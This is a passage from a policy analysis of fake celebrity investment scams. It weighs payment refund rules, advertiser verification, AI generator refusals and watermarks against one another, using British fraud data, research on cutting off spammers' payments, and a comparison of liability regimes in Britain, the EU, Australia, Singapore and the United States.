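UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the evaluation. APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* (Seers, 2026) described this as the sharpest increase since the pandemic boom in online scams. In the first half of 2026, APP losses were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, including £126.3 million from investment scams (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

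Much of the difference comes from how each source handles dates. Suppose someone sees a fake Starmer advertisement in June 2024, pays over the summer and realises in December 2025 that it was a scam. UK Finance records the loss when the bank closes the claim, perhaps in January 2026. Frontier Economics would assign it to the summer of 2024 but leave it out of the main estimate because the victim took more than six months to report it.

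Victims take longest to report investment scams. The evaluation cites 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that helps victims claim refunds, which suggest that the average delay may be as long as 18 months. Refundee's clients may have unusually complicated cases, so the usual delay could be shorter. But even with a one-year delay, many of the investment losses UK Finance reported for 2025 would have come from payments made before the rule took effect.

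Dates do not explain the whole increase, though. Excluding investment scams, the losses in UK Finance's claims were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Frontier Economics treats this as reassuring because its own data show almost the same rise when sorted by claim date. The match shows that the two datasets agree, but both show an increase.

Business Quarter reports that APP cases rose 25% in the first half of 2026 and that about 69% of them were purchase scams, which people usually notice quickly. Losses to advance fee scams rose 73%, to £34 million. So some of the growth since the middle of 2025 is probably real, and part of the saving in the rule's first year may already have gone. UK Finance says refunds are important but are not stopping the fraud.

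### The gap around investment scams

Frontier Economics did not estimate the rule's effect on investment scams, which made up 29% of APP losses in April 2023. Its data ended in September 2025, and too many victims from the previous 12 months had yet to come forward. The finding of a 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about fraud that uses fake celebrities to sell investments. If the 18-month delay is right, UK Finance's figures for the second half of 2026 will be among the first in which most investment losses come from payments made under the rule.

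The same delay can make victims ineligible for refunds. They must report the scam within 13 months of it happening, so a victim who trusts a false dashboard for 18 months would be too late. The evaluation covered only the rule's first 12 months, so it could not include these cases.

The rule does not cover payments to crypto exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts, except when the evidence shows that the customer did not control the receiving account. Karen might have tried to use this exception, since the callers guided what she did with her account. The rule does cover frauds in which the money passes through a second bank account in the victim's name and then goes by domestic transfer to a mule, but the gang can avoid it by having the victim buy cryptocurrency instead.

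Losses on payments to exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, and claims rose from 22,000 to 52,000. These are rough estimates, scaled up from 13 firms that handle a little over half of Faster Payments. The £94 million increase is larger than the £73 million saving, but one cannot simply be subtracted from the other because the figures overlap: many firms include crypto scams in the data behind the saving.

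The timing only weakly supports the idea that the rule caused the shift. Crypto losses were already growing before the PSR finalised the rules, grew faster during the nine months of preparation, and dipped slightly after October 2024. This looks more like general growth in crypto fraud than a sudden move away from newly protected transfers. But these figures are also recorded by the date of the claim, so a shift in late 2024 might take a year or more to show up fully.

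International transfers give stronger evidence of displacement. Losses were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025, while the number of cases went from 3,200 to 11,900. The rise came as domestic controls tightened, and most of Frontier Economics' interviewees believed fraudsters were moving at least some of their activity to other payment methods. The evaluation also cites a study of 1.19 million posts on criminal forums, which found more discussion of ways round anti-fraud technology after firms introduced it.

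Scams between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes, rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, mostly for small sums. When UK Finance published its annual figures, Which? (2026) pointed to the sharp increase in both same-bank and international scams. A bank that holds both accounts can see the whole transfer, so same-bank scams should be among the easiest to catch.

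Extending the rule to exchanges would give them the same reason to intervene that it gave firms holding mule accounts. An exchange can see when a new customer sends every deposit straight to someone else's wallet, and it could delay the first few withdrawals. The victim's bank can act earlier by blocking or limiting transfers to exchanges, as some British firms now do, but it cannot easily tell a victim from a customer who simply wants to buy bitcoin.

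### What victims get back

By 31 March 2026, firms had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims they judged eligible, for payments made since the rule began in October 2024 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 they refunded £72.6 million, the most in any quarter, and closed 82% of claims within five business days. Quarterly refunds should rise for a while even if fraud doesn't, because the figures exclude payments made before the rule and victims of slower scams are only now coming forward.

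The 88% leaves out claims that firms rejected, including those outside the rule. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed scams over Faster Payments, as far as the data allowed, and found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The 65% is a better guide to a victim's chances of a refund before anyone has decided whether the rule applies. Signatories to the old code refunded 73% and other firms 35%, although some of this gap reflects differences in how firms record cases and how many of their customers buy crypto.

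Firms also apply the same exceptions differently. One refused more than 25% of claims because it judged the customer careless, while others refused none for that reason. The share of claimants whom firms considered vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. The PSR said it would consult before the end of 2026 on making these decisions more consistent.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Before the rule took effect, some banks warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. One firm gave Frontier Economics the example of a customer who buys expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without checking the seller, because the bank will refund the money within a day. The firm admitted it could not prove the rule had caused such behaviour. Consumer groups said there was no evidence of it.

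Most customers do not know enough about the rule to rely on it. In a PSR survey of 1,509 people in January 2025, only 24% knew that it existed, and only half of recent victims had tried to get their money back. The survey took place three months after the rule began, so awareness has probably grown since. Of people whom a bank had already refunded, 53% were confident that they would be refunded if they were defrauded again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims and were asked about a first fraud.

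Firms rejected only 2% of claims for customers' lack of care in the first quarter of 2026. This is weaker evidence than the regulator suggests, because some firms say the standard is too hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. The share of claims from people who had claimed before is more informative. It was already growing before October 2024 and did not grow faster afterwards, though the data miss repeat claims made to a different firm.

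Eighteen firms suspected customers of inventing about 1,500 claims a quarter before the rule and 2,600 under it. The value of these claims rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The whole increase came from medium and large firms that had not signed the old code. Firms reject only 0.5% of claims by value as proven false, but the share that is actually false is probably higher because firms often lack the evidence to refuse a claim.

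Moral hazard would most likely appear in small purchases, where the buyer may suspect a problem and decide to risk it. Purchase scam payments have risen by more than 10% since the rule began, which could be a sign of this but could also have other causes, such as the growth of online trade. The optional £100 deduction allows a test, because if refunds make buyers careless, small purchase scams should have grown faster at firms that waive the deduction than at firms that apply it.

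The objection is much weaker for investment fraud. Customers can only gamble on a refund if they suspect a scam, and Karen thought the advertisement was news. Customers who do have doubts would be risking far more than the price of a pair of trainers, and the rule does not guarantee a refund if the money goes through a crypto exchange.

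## Which layer reduces losses most?

The evidence for reducing victims' losses is strongest for payment firms, but that doesn't show that they reduce losses most. A fair comparison has to allow for fraud that never reaches a given layer, and for fraudsters who find another route when a layer stops them.

### One formula for every layer

The net effect of a measure can be written as:

net effect = share of the fraud covered × share of that stopped × (1 − share displaced)

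The share covered is the part of the fraud that passes through a point where the measure applies. The share displaced is the part of the blocked fraud that comes back through another tool, country or payment method. The table applies the formula to fake celebrity endorsements.

| Measure | Covered | Stopped | Displaced | Net effect | Net effect if nobody could switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator refusals | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.8 (assumed) | 0.9 (assumed) | 4.0% | 40% |
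| Watermarks and labels | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.03 (assumed) | 0.9 (assumed) | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Advertiser verification | 1 (assumed) | 0.29 (Meta's tests) | 0.5 (assumed) | 14.5% | 29% |
| Payment controls | 1 (assumed) | 0.21 (British data) | 39/73 (upper estimate) | 9.8% | 21% |

Only the payment and verification rows contain measurements. The 29% is the largest immediate fall in scam advertisements that Meta found when it tested verification, and the 21% is the fall in British losses to bank transfer scams under the refund rule. The displacement figure for payments is the £39 million rise in international scams divided by the £73 million saved at home, which assumes the rule caused the whole rise.

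The other figures are guesses. The 0.8 for refusals is close to the 78% of harmful attempts that OpenAI's image generator blocked in its wrongdoing test, but that test didn't involve celebrity video. The 0.03 for watermarks is the product of the earlier illustrative shares for a mark that survives, a platform that looks for it and labels the file, and a viewer who acts on the label.

If the layers work independently, a fraud succeeds only when it gets through all of them. The combined effect is therefore one minus the product of what each layer lets through:

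1 − (0.96 × 0.9985 × 0.855 × 0.902) ≈ 26%

Without watermarks, the combined reduction in losses is still 26%. It could be as low as 14.5%, the reduction from verification alone, if every layer stops the same careless gangs, or as high as 28% if each layer stops different gangs.

### How firm is the ranking?

The ranking of refusals depends on how many refused fraudsters find another generator, which nobody has measured. Refusals come third if 90% do, as assumed in the table, but would come first, reducing losses by 40%, if none did. They would match payment controls at 76% and verification at 64%. The 90% figure is plausible because fraudsters can download a capable model and run it privately.

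The order of the top two is just as uncertain. If the refund rule caused only half the rise in international scams, payment controls would reduce losses by a net 15.4%, slightly more than verification would. If half of celebrity investment fraud went through crypto exchanges, and the controls did nothing there, the net reduction would be 4.9%.

The table also compares numbers of advertisements with amounts of money. Of every 100 APP scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures, 71 were purchase scams and six were investment scams, which accounted for 38% of the money lost. Preventing 29 of the 100 would reduce losses by about 8% if all 29 were purchase scams, and by about 45% if they included all six investment scams. Gangs running investment scams can best afford a false identity, so verification probably reduces losses by a smaller percentage than it reduces advertisements.

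The table assumes full coverage for verification because fake celebrity endorsements usually reach victims through paid advertisements, which isn't true of scams in general. Frontier Economics cites the regulator's finding that 30% of APP losses by value start on online platforms and 31% with calls and texts. With coverage of 0.3, verification would reduce total APP losses by a net 4.4% at most, less than half the reduction from payment controls. A government might therefore start with advertising if it is mainly worried about celebrity fakes, or with payments if it is worried about all scams.

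Fraudsters can also switch from paid advertisements to unpaid content. Meta estimated in a December 2024 presentation that users saw 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake listings and dating profiles, on top of 15 billion scam advertisements, according to the Reuters articles on the Pulitzer Prizes website. In one case, which required neither a celebrity nor an advertiser's identity, someone took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote cryptocurrency. A former colleague lost C$40,000 (about $28,000) because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend.

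### How good is the evidence on each layer?

| Measure | Outcome measured | Design | Main weakness | Evidence on victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator refusals | Harmful prompts blocked; consent checks on voices | Developers' own tests; a small outside audit | Tests don't follow fraudsters who switch tools | None |
| Watermarks and labels | Detection after editing; posts labelled; belief in labelled headlines | Laboratory tests, audits, survey experiments | Experiments didn't put an AI label on an offer of money | None |
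| Screening of advertisements | Removals, users' complaints, revenue from banned advertisements | Companies' before-and-after figures | Companies choose what to count | None |
| Advertiser verification | Scam advertisements | Meta's internal tests; Taiwan's before-and-after counts | Other measures began at about the same time | Weak: losses fell in Taiwan, but the cause is unclear |
| Payment controls and refunds | Money lost through bank transfers | Before-and-after model; comparison of firms with different incentives | No untreated group; too early to judge investment scams | Moderate for bank transfers, weak for investment fraud |

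Only the payment layer has an estimated effect on losses. The fall in the British data is much too large to be chance (p < 0.00001), but the p-value doesn't show whether the refund rule or something else that changed at the same time caused it. The comparison between firms is better evidence that the rule mattered.

A measure marked "None" in the last column may still reduce losses. The tests of refusals and watermarks stop before any money changes hands, so they couldn't have detected an effect on losses.

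The Ontario trial is the only randomised test that followed people as far as choosing an investment. It doesn't fit neatly into any row because it tested simulated browser warnings with imaginary money.

Platform screening is missing from the worked example because companies don't publish the share of scams they miss, but results from Meta's China team allow a rough estimate. Meta believed that about a quarter of all its advertisements for scams and banned products came from China, and the team cut the share of Chinese revenue from such advertisements by 53%. Multiplying the two gives a 13% cut in banned advertising worldwide, less than half of verification's 29%, though the team dealt with only one country's advertisers. Neither figure accounts for displacement.

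Advertisers removed by screening can also move to other accounts. When Meta staff proposed closing a group of Chinese accounts in 2025, they expected this to happen and wrote, "It's likely the revenue will return."

Fraudsters can pass verification checks. An analysis by Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that ratio is exact, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising.

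### Cutting off the spammers' banks

Computer scientists faced the same choice of layers with spam email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software from the emailed link to the bank that took the money. They collected nearly a billion links between August and October 2010, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases.

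The researchers judged an intervention by what it would cost the seller, counting both the price of replacing whatever the defender took away and the sales lost in the meantime. By this measure, an input supplied mostly by a few companies isn't necessarily a good target, because sellers may be able to replace it cheaply. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names in the spam, but a seller could buy a new name for under a dollar. Web hosting was even easier to replace, with thousands of providers and some virtual servers costing as little as $30 a month.

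Only three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. Arranging a new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took days or weeks, and the provider usually withheld part of the seller's revenue in case customers complained. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to these banks and update the list of banks faster than sellers could open new accounts.

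Brand owners and card networks then tried something similar. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit from a website and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which traced the seller's bank and could fine it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 sales networks for two years and recorded what happened the next time they placed an order after a merchant account went out of use.

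| Next purchase from the same network | Accounts with a complaint (48) | Accounts without one (185) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 46% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, and accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. But about four in five networks still took the next payment, and the failure rate was only three percentage points higher than for accounts without a complaint. For medicines, the failure rate was lower after a complaint, at 13% against 18% without one.

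The result for pirated software was much better. Six of the 16 purchases made after a complaint failed, compared with eight of the 44 made without one. One large software manufacturer had pursued every seller and complained about each new account. A member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for this software. A week later, a member reported that all the sales networks had closed.

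Even complaints that failed to stop the next purchase hurt the sellers. Sellers who moved to another bank could lose the money the old one had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. To screen out undercover buyers, some sellers began to demand identity documents, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were then going through. Others disguised their payments with false business codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacies' card transactions carried the correct code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one.

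McCoy and colleagues concluded that occasional complaints raise sellers' costs, but closing sellers down takes relentless follow-up. Google (2015) reported a more modest success against another criminal input, accounts registered in bulk. By investigating how people register them, it raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30–40%.

A rise like that matters much less when the input is cheap. If the £100 false identity in the earlier example cost 40% more, a gang would pay only another 0.4 pence per person, even if the account reached just 10,000 people before it was banned.

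### Mules as the bottleneck

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, made a similar argument about stolen bank passwords. American banks must refund customers for transfers they didn't authorise, so banks make sure they can reverse transfers that need only a password. A thief therefore needs someone to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one.

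Suppose a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes back the $9,000 from the mule, who therefore loses the $8,100 wired abroad. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

In this account, mules are scarcer than stolen passwords. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year, while most mules handled only one transfer. Criminals also offered stolen account details for 5% of the balance or less. Florêncio and Herley infer that the person who can empty the account does the valuable work, since nobody would sell a usable $5,000 account for a few dollars. They are cautious about these prices because nobody had observed a completed sale.

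The same reasoning suggests that a convincing celebrity video, like a stolen password, is cheap but worth little without a way to collect the money. It also supports the assumption that when AI generators refuse to make these videos, fraudsters mostly switch to other tools.

### Does this work for instant payments and crypto?

Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to unauthorised transfers from American consumers' accounts. In a celebrity investment scam, the victim sends the money willingly, and it is much harder to recover. In five thefts from businesses and a charity that Florêncio and Herley cite, banks blocked or reversed about 79% of the $5 million taken. Under the British refund rule, receiving firms have returned only 16% of the value of claims. The gap is very large, although the 79% figure comes from only five publicised cases.

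Instant payments probably also let each mule handle more transfers. British victims have made about 35,000 scam payments a month since the refund rule began, or roughly 420,000 a year. If each mule received only one, gangs would need about one mule for every payment that didn't go to an exchange. UK Finance's members disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, about one for every 34 payments. So either each mule now handles many payments or banks miss most mules, and probably both are true.

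Targeting mule accounts still seems useful for domestic transfers. Once receiving firms had to pay half of each refund, those with the most incoming fraud cut it sharply. If gangs could easily have moved to other British banks, total losses would not have fallen as they did.

Cryptocurrency fits the old model badly because victims can send money from their own exchange accounts, so scammers don't need to recruit mules. In 2012 McCoy and colleagues reported that sellers had tried Bitcoin and PayPal without success. Ordinary customers didn't know how to use Bitcoin and could buy elsewhere with a card. In an investment scam, a patient caller explains every step, as Karen's callers did, and the victim isn't comparing shops.

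Card networks could also threaten any bank, in any country, with fines or expulsion. Bitcoin has no organisation with that power over exchanges. Regulators can supervise exchanges in their own countries, but a gang can direct victims to an exchange elsewhere.

The spam research applies better to the small first payments. Karen made her first two, of about $250 each, by credit card, and a business needs a merchant account to accept credit cards. Investigators could answer scam advertisements, make the first payment and ask the card network to trace the account, much as brand owners did with counterfeit software. Gangs could respond by asking for cryptocurrency from the start, but paying that way is a bigger step for someone who has only just left a phone number.

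The same method suits fake celebrity pill advertisements even better, because the buyer usually pays the full price by card. A few dozen test purchases might show whether these sellers depend on as few banks as the spammers did. Investigators would have to send small sums to criminals, as Levchenko and colleagues did, and would need legal advice and a cooperative card issuer.

### Which layer can reach a victim who already believes?

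Refusals by AI generators and labels on AI content weaken only one source of the scam's appeal, the celebrity's authority. Scammers can still pair a real photograph with an invented quotation and promise a large reward.

Blocking the advertisement removes the celebrity, the reward and the link to the fake news page together, before the person has left a phone number. People who have taken a first step are much more likely to lose money, so this is the best place to stop the scam from attracting them. But it doesn't help anyone whose number a gang already has, because callers can keep working through their lists.

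Once the calls begin, only the payment layer can still interrupt the scam. A bank can prevent much of the loss even after the first few payments. If the average investment scam consists of a first payment of £250 and then three much larger payments of equal size, stopping the scam at the third payment saves about 66% of the money, and stopping it at the fourth saves 33%. Gangs usually ask for more each time, so stopping a scam late probably saves a larger share than these figures suggest.

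The bank has to act when the fraudster's influence is strongest, and Karen paid despite a written warning. Holding the payment for a day doesn't depend on persuading the victim. It also gives relatives or bank staff time to step in and takes away the urgency the caller has created. These are reasons to test holds before spending more on warning screens, though nobody has yet shown that holds work better.

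Payment controls are much weaker when the victim buys real shares. In March 2025 American prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a Chinese stock scam. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had led people to WhatsApp groups, where supposed American investment advisers steered them into buying shares at vastly inflated prices. As in the Swedish case, a bank would have seen only customers buying shares. This kind of fraud is easier to notice in the advertisement and the chat group than in the payment.

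## Who bears the loss under present law?

A firm that has to pay for a scam has a reason to prevent the next one, so rules about who pays can reduce losses as well as compensate victims.

### Four ways to choose who pays

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the best-known economic answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The law should place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm for the least money, even if someone else did more to cause it. That party will then pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the losses.

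The gangs could prevent their own frauds at no cost, but courts rarely reach them. Victims could refuse to pay, but they can't weigh a risk they don't know about. That leaves the firms in between, and the figures don't show which of them could prevent the fraud most cheaply. Under the refund rule, British payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year and losses fell by £73 million. If the rule caused the whole fall, each pound of loss avoided cost 60p to 77p.

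Verifying every advertiser would cost Meta about $2 billion. To match the payment firms' ratio of losses prevented to cost, verification would have to prevent $2.6 billion to $3.3 billion in losses. If it cut losses by 29%, as it cut scam advertisements in Meta's tests, advertising on Meta's platforms would have to cause $9 billion to $11 billion in losses over the period that the $2 billion covers. Nobody has measured those losses. The calculation also leaves out the revenue Meta would lose, much of which comes from fraudsters.

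A rule based on fault puts the loss on whoever behaved badly, such as a platform that keeps selling space to advertisers the regulator has already reported, a bank that ignores an obvious warning sign, or a reckless customer. Someone has to prove the failure in each case, which is slow and expensive for thousands of small claims.

If liability followed profit from the harm, the platform would bear the loss, because it keeps the advertising fee while a bank earns little or nothing from the transfer. But the fee is tiny compared with the harm. The fake Starmer advertisements, for example, cost £21,000 to run, which is less than the combined losses of two average investment scam victims. Taking the fee away would remove a motive for tolerating scams but compensate very few victims.

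One reason to charge Meta and the large banks, rather than a small payment firm or a developer who gives a model away, is that they can better afford to compensate victims. Calabresi also saw value in spreading losses, because a sum that would ruin one person costs a million customers very little each.

Splitting a loss between firms weakens each firm's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a control costs 70p for every £1 of fraud it stops. Society gains 30p, but a firm that uses the control and pays half of each refund saves 50p and so loses 20p. If a platform became a third equal payer, each firm would save only 33p. Making one firm pay everything when it breaks a specific duty avoids this problem, but gives the firm no reason to do more than its duty.

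### Five regimes compared

The table applies each regime to someone who sees a fake celebrity advertisement and sends money by domestic bank transfer to a mule account.

| Regime | Who pays | After what failure | Limit | Would this victim get a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | None needed | £85,000 | Usually |
| EU, new rules (not yet law) | The victim's payment firm, which can sometimes recover the money from others | None needed if the fraudster posed as the victim's bank; otherwise a failure to screen the payment | Full amount | Usually not |
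| Australia | Any bank, phone company or platform that broke its duties | Failure to take reasonable steps against scams | No fixed sum | Only if a firm broke its duties |
| Singapore | The bank, or else the phone company | Breach of a listed duty in a phishing case | Full amount | No |
| United States | Usually nobody | Banks refund only payments the customer did not authorise | Not applicable | Usually not |

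Britain's rule comes closest to Calabresi's approach, because victims get their money back without anyone first having to argue about fault. But platforms pay none of that money. The Online Safety Act 2023 provides for duties on the largest services to prevent fraudulent advertising, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, though the fines don't repay victims or banks.

### What the EU has agreed

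Present EU law mainly protects people whose money a thief moves without permission. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerns a Polish bank customer who typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website, and a thief then transferred about €700. The court ruled that the bank must refund such a payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money from her afterwards, but it must prove the negligence.

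The planned Payment Services Regulation would require banks to refund one kind of payment that victims make themselves. Under the April 2026 text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a bank must refund a consumer deceived by a fraudster who posed as that bank through one of its own channels, such as its phone number. The bank has 15 business days from receiving the police report to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse only for fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) points out that the rule does not cover a fraudster who poses as an investment adviser.

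In the text's preamble, the lawmakers argue that a right to a refund for every fraud would be disproportionate and very costly, and might make customers less careful. The British evidence gives little support to the worry about carelessness in investment fraud, where victims rarely suspect anything.

A platform may also have to pay, but only to the payment firm. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform will be liable to a firm that has refunded a customer if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Payment firms must report such content to the platform, so their reports could later be evidence that it knew about it.

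However, this right covers only refunds for unauthorised payments and for bank impersonation. If someone sends €10,000 to a money mule after watching a fake Starmer advertisement, the bank usually owes no refund, so it has nothing to recover from Meta, even if Meta ignored reports about the advertisement. Negotiators discussed wider liability for platforms but dropped it, according to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), a law firm's summary.

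If investment fraudsters use remote access to make the transfer themselves, the payment is unauthorised and the bank must normally refund it. The platform could then owe the bank compensation if it had known about the advertisement. Karen's callers had remote access to her device, but they got her to make the transfers herself.

The regulation also requires the victim's payment firm to screen a payment before sending it, and the receiving firm to screen it before releasing the money. If the victim's firm cannot show that both did so, it must refund the payment. This rule covers every kind of scam, but a firm that screened the payment and missed the fraud would probably have met the requirement. The platform does not have to contribute to these refunds.

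Very large platforms must also ask advertisers of regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse those who provide none. The text rules out a general duty to monitor what people advertise. A gang that doesn't describe its advertisement as financial could therefore avoid the check, as the Reuters reporter's test advertisement did in Britain.

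None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC Legal, so the new refunds cannot begin before autumn 2028.

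Until then, the EU's main power over platforms is the Digital Services Act. If the European Commission confirms its preliminary finding against Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. None of that money would go to victims.

### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, takes a fault-based approach. The government chose banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms, including social media, as the first sectors to be covered. Firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. A victim complains to the firm first, can then go to an independent complaints body, and can also sue for damages. Several firms may have to share the loss.

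This is the only one of the five regimes designed to make platforms directly compensate victims of fake investment advertisements. Consumer groups wanted automatic refunds on the British model, because victims would struggle to prove their case without seeing what a bank or platform knew. Karen would have needed to show how Meta's software had assessed the bond advertisement and how Halifax's had assessed her transfers. The complaints body can ask for such records, and the framework's success depends heavily on how firmly it does so.

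Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets a fixed order for who pays. It covers phishing, in which a thief uses a fake website or app to trick customers into revealing their login details, then makes the payments. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in a listed duty, such as imposing a 12-hour wait after someone activates a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, for example by failing to filter scam texts, the phone company pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

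Under this order, victims do not have to argue over how the loss is shared, and a bank can be liable for the full amount because of a single omission. But the framework excludes scams in which the customer authorises the payment, so it does not protect victims of fake celebrity investments. It also does not make social media companies pay, although Singapore regulates their advertising through other laws.

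### Section 230 and the American lawsuits

American banks generally don't have to refund payments that a fraudster persuaded the customer to make. Victims therefore often sue the platform, where the main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. A newspaper could face a claim for publishing a fake endorsement, but Facebook usually can't, even though it sold the ad space.

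The protection has limits. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed scam victims to sue Meta for breaking promises in its terms of service, but not for negligence. That year a trial judge refused to dismiss a suit against Meta by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose face fraudsters had used in cryptocurrency advertisements. The parties disputed whether Meta's advertising tools had helped to create the advertisements.

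Courts have mostly sided with Meta in the 2026 cases. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two Florida financial advisers, John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, allege that fraudsters used their likenesses to promote shares in Pheton Holdings, and that Meta profited from the scam and did too little to stop it. The court dismissed their first complaint in March under Section 230, according to Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026).

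The advisers then dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp group chats, which Meta cannot read. Meta called the concession "fatal", arguing that any harm would have come entirely from other people's private messages. At a hearing in August the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

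In a related case, *Bouck*, the same judge decided that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because its own AI advertising tools had generated the offending text and images. The case then failed on separate securities-law grounds. In July a judge dismissed two more proposed class actions over Meta's AI tools, which involved nearly $30 million in investor losses, because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

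Victims of fake trading platforms may avoid that obstacle because they never bought listed shares. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) describes a September class action by three people who followed Facebook or Instagram advertisements into WhatsApp groups and then sent money or cryptocurrency to scammers. They allege that Meta actively helps create, place and target scam advertisements. If they prove this, their case would look more like *Bouck* than *Suddeth*.

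Even a weak claim can now be expensive for Meta to fight. In August, in a social media addiction case, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from a lawsuit (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). If a judge rejects the defence early, Meta may have to go through a trial before it can appeal.

### State governments and Congress

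In June 2025 more than 40 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Meta asking it to act against investment scam advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of famous investors. The US Virgin Islands sued the company that December, relying partly on the documents Reuters had published. Governments can seek penalties and changes in conduct without tracing each victim's loss to one advertisement, but Section 230 is still an obstacle.

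The SCAM Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make platforms verify their advertisers. A Democratic bill from 2024, which did not pass, would have extended bank refunds to payments that fraudsters trick customers into making, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. In June 2026 a House committee approved a package that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud. Lawmakers clashed over whether federal standards should replace state ones, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026).

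### Banks against platforms

The banks' best argument is that platforms sell fraudsters access to victims and pay nothing when the fraud succeeds. When Meta announced a scheme in 2024 to share fraud data with British banks, Revolut, a British payment firm, complained that platforms had no incentive to act while they paid none of the refunds. Meta limited how much revenue its fraud team could cost the company, which supports the point. By the time banks see the payment, the fraudster may have been coaching the victim for days.

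The platforms' best argument is that they can no longer see what the victim does after the early stages of the scam, while the bank can see the money leave. The British regulator's data give this some support because they link Meta's products to a much smaller share of losses than of cases, although they probably understate the losses from investment fraud. A platform that had to pay for every scam it missed might reject small financial firms or honest advertisers who use AI footage. And if platforms paid part of every refund, banks would have less reason to stop the payment.

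A rule that makes platforms pay after they ignore a report resolves much of the platforms' objection. When an advertiser the FCA has already reported keeps advertising, Meta does not need to see the victims' bank payments to know that something is wrong. The EU has adopted this principle but excluded the investment scams where it would help most.

According to the internal documents, Meta estimated that a broader rule making it liable for scams in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. British refunds would probably be a small part of that, since losses linked to Meta's products in Britain came to £62.7 million in 2023.

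Liability on that scale would give Meta more reason to prevent scams. If verification cut that liability by 29%, Meta would save about $2.7 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of checking every advertiser worldwide. The saving would not also cover the advertising revenue Meta expects to lose, up to $7.9 billion a year, but it would reduce the net cost of verification. The EU text gives Meta a much weaker incentive because it covers so few of the scams.

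### Where AI companies appear

None of the refund regimes names AI model developers. PwC Legal's list of businesses covered by the new EU regulation includes hosting services and makers of mobile devices, but no AI developers. Breaches of the marking rules in the EU's AI Act can lead to fines but not refunds.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses like Karen's.

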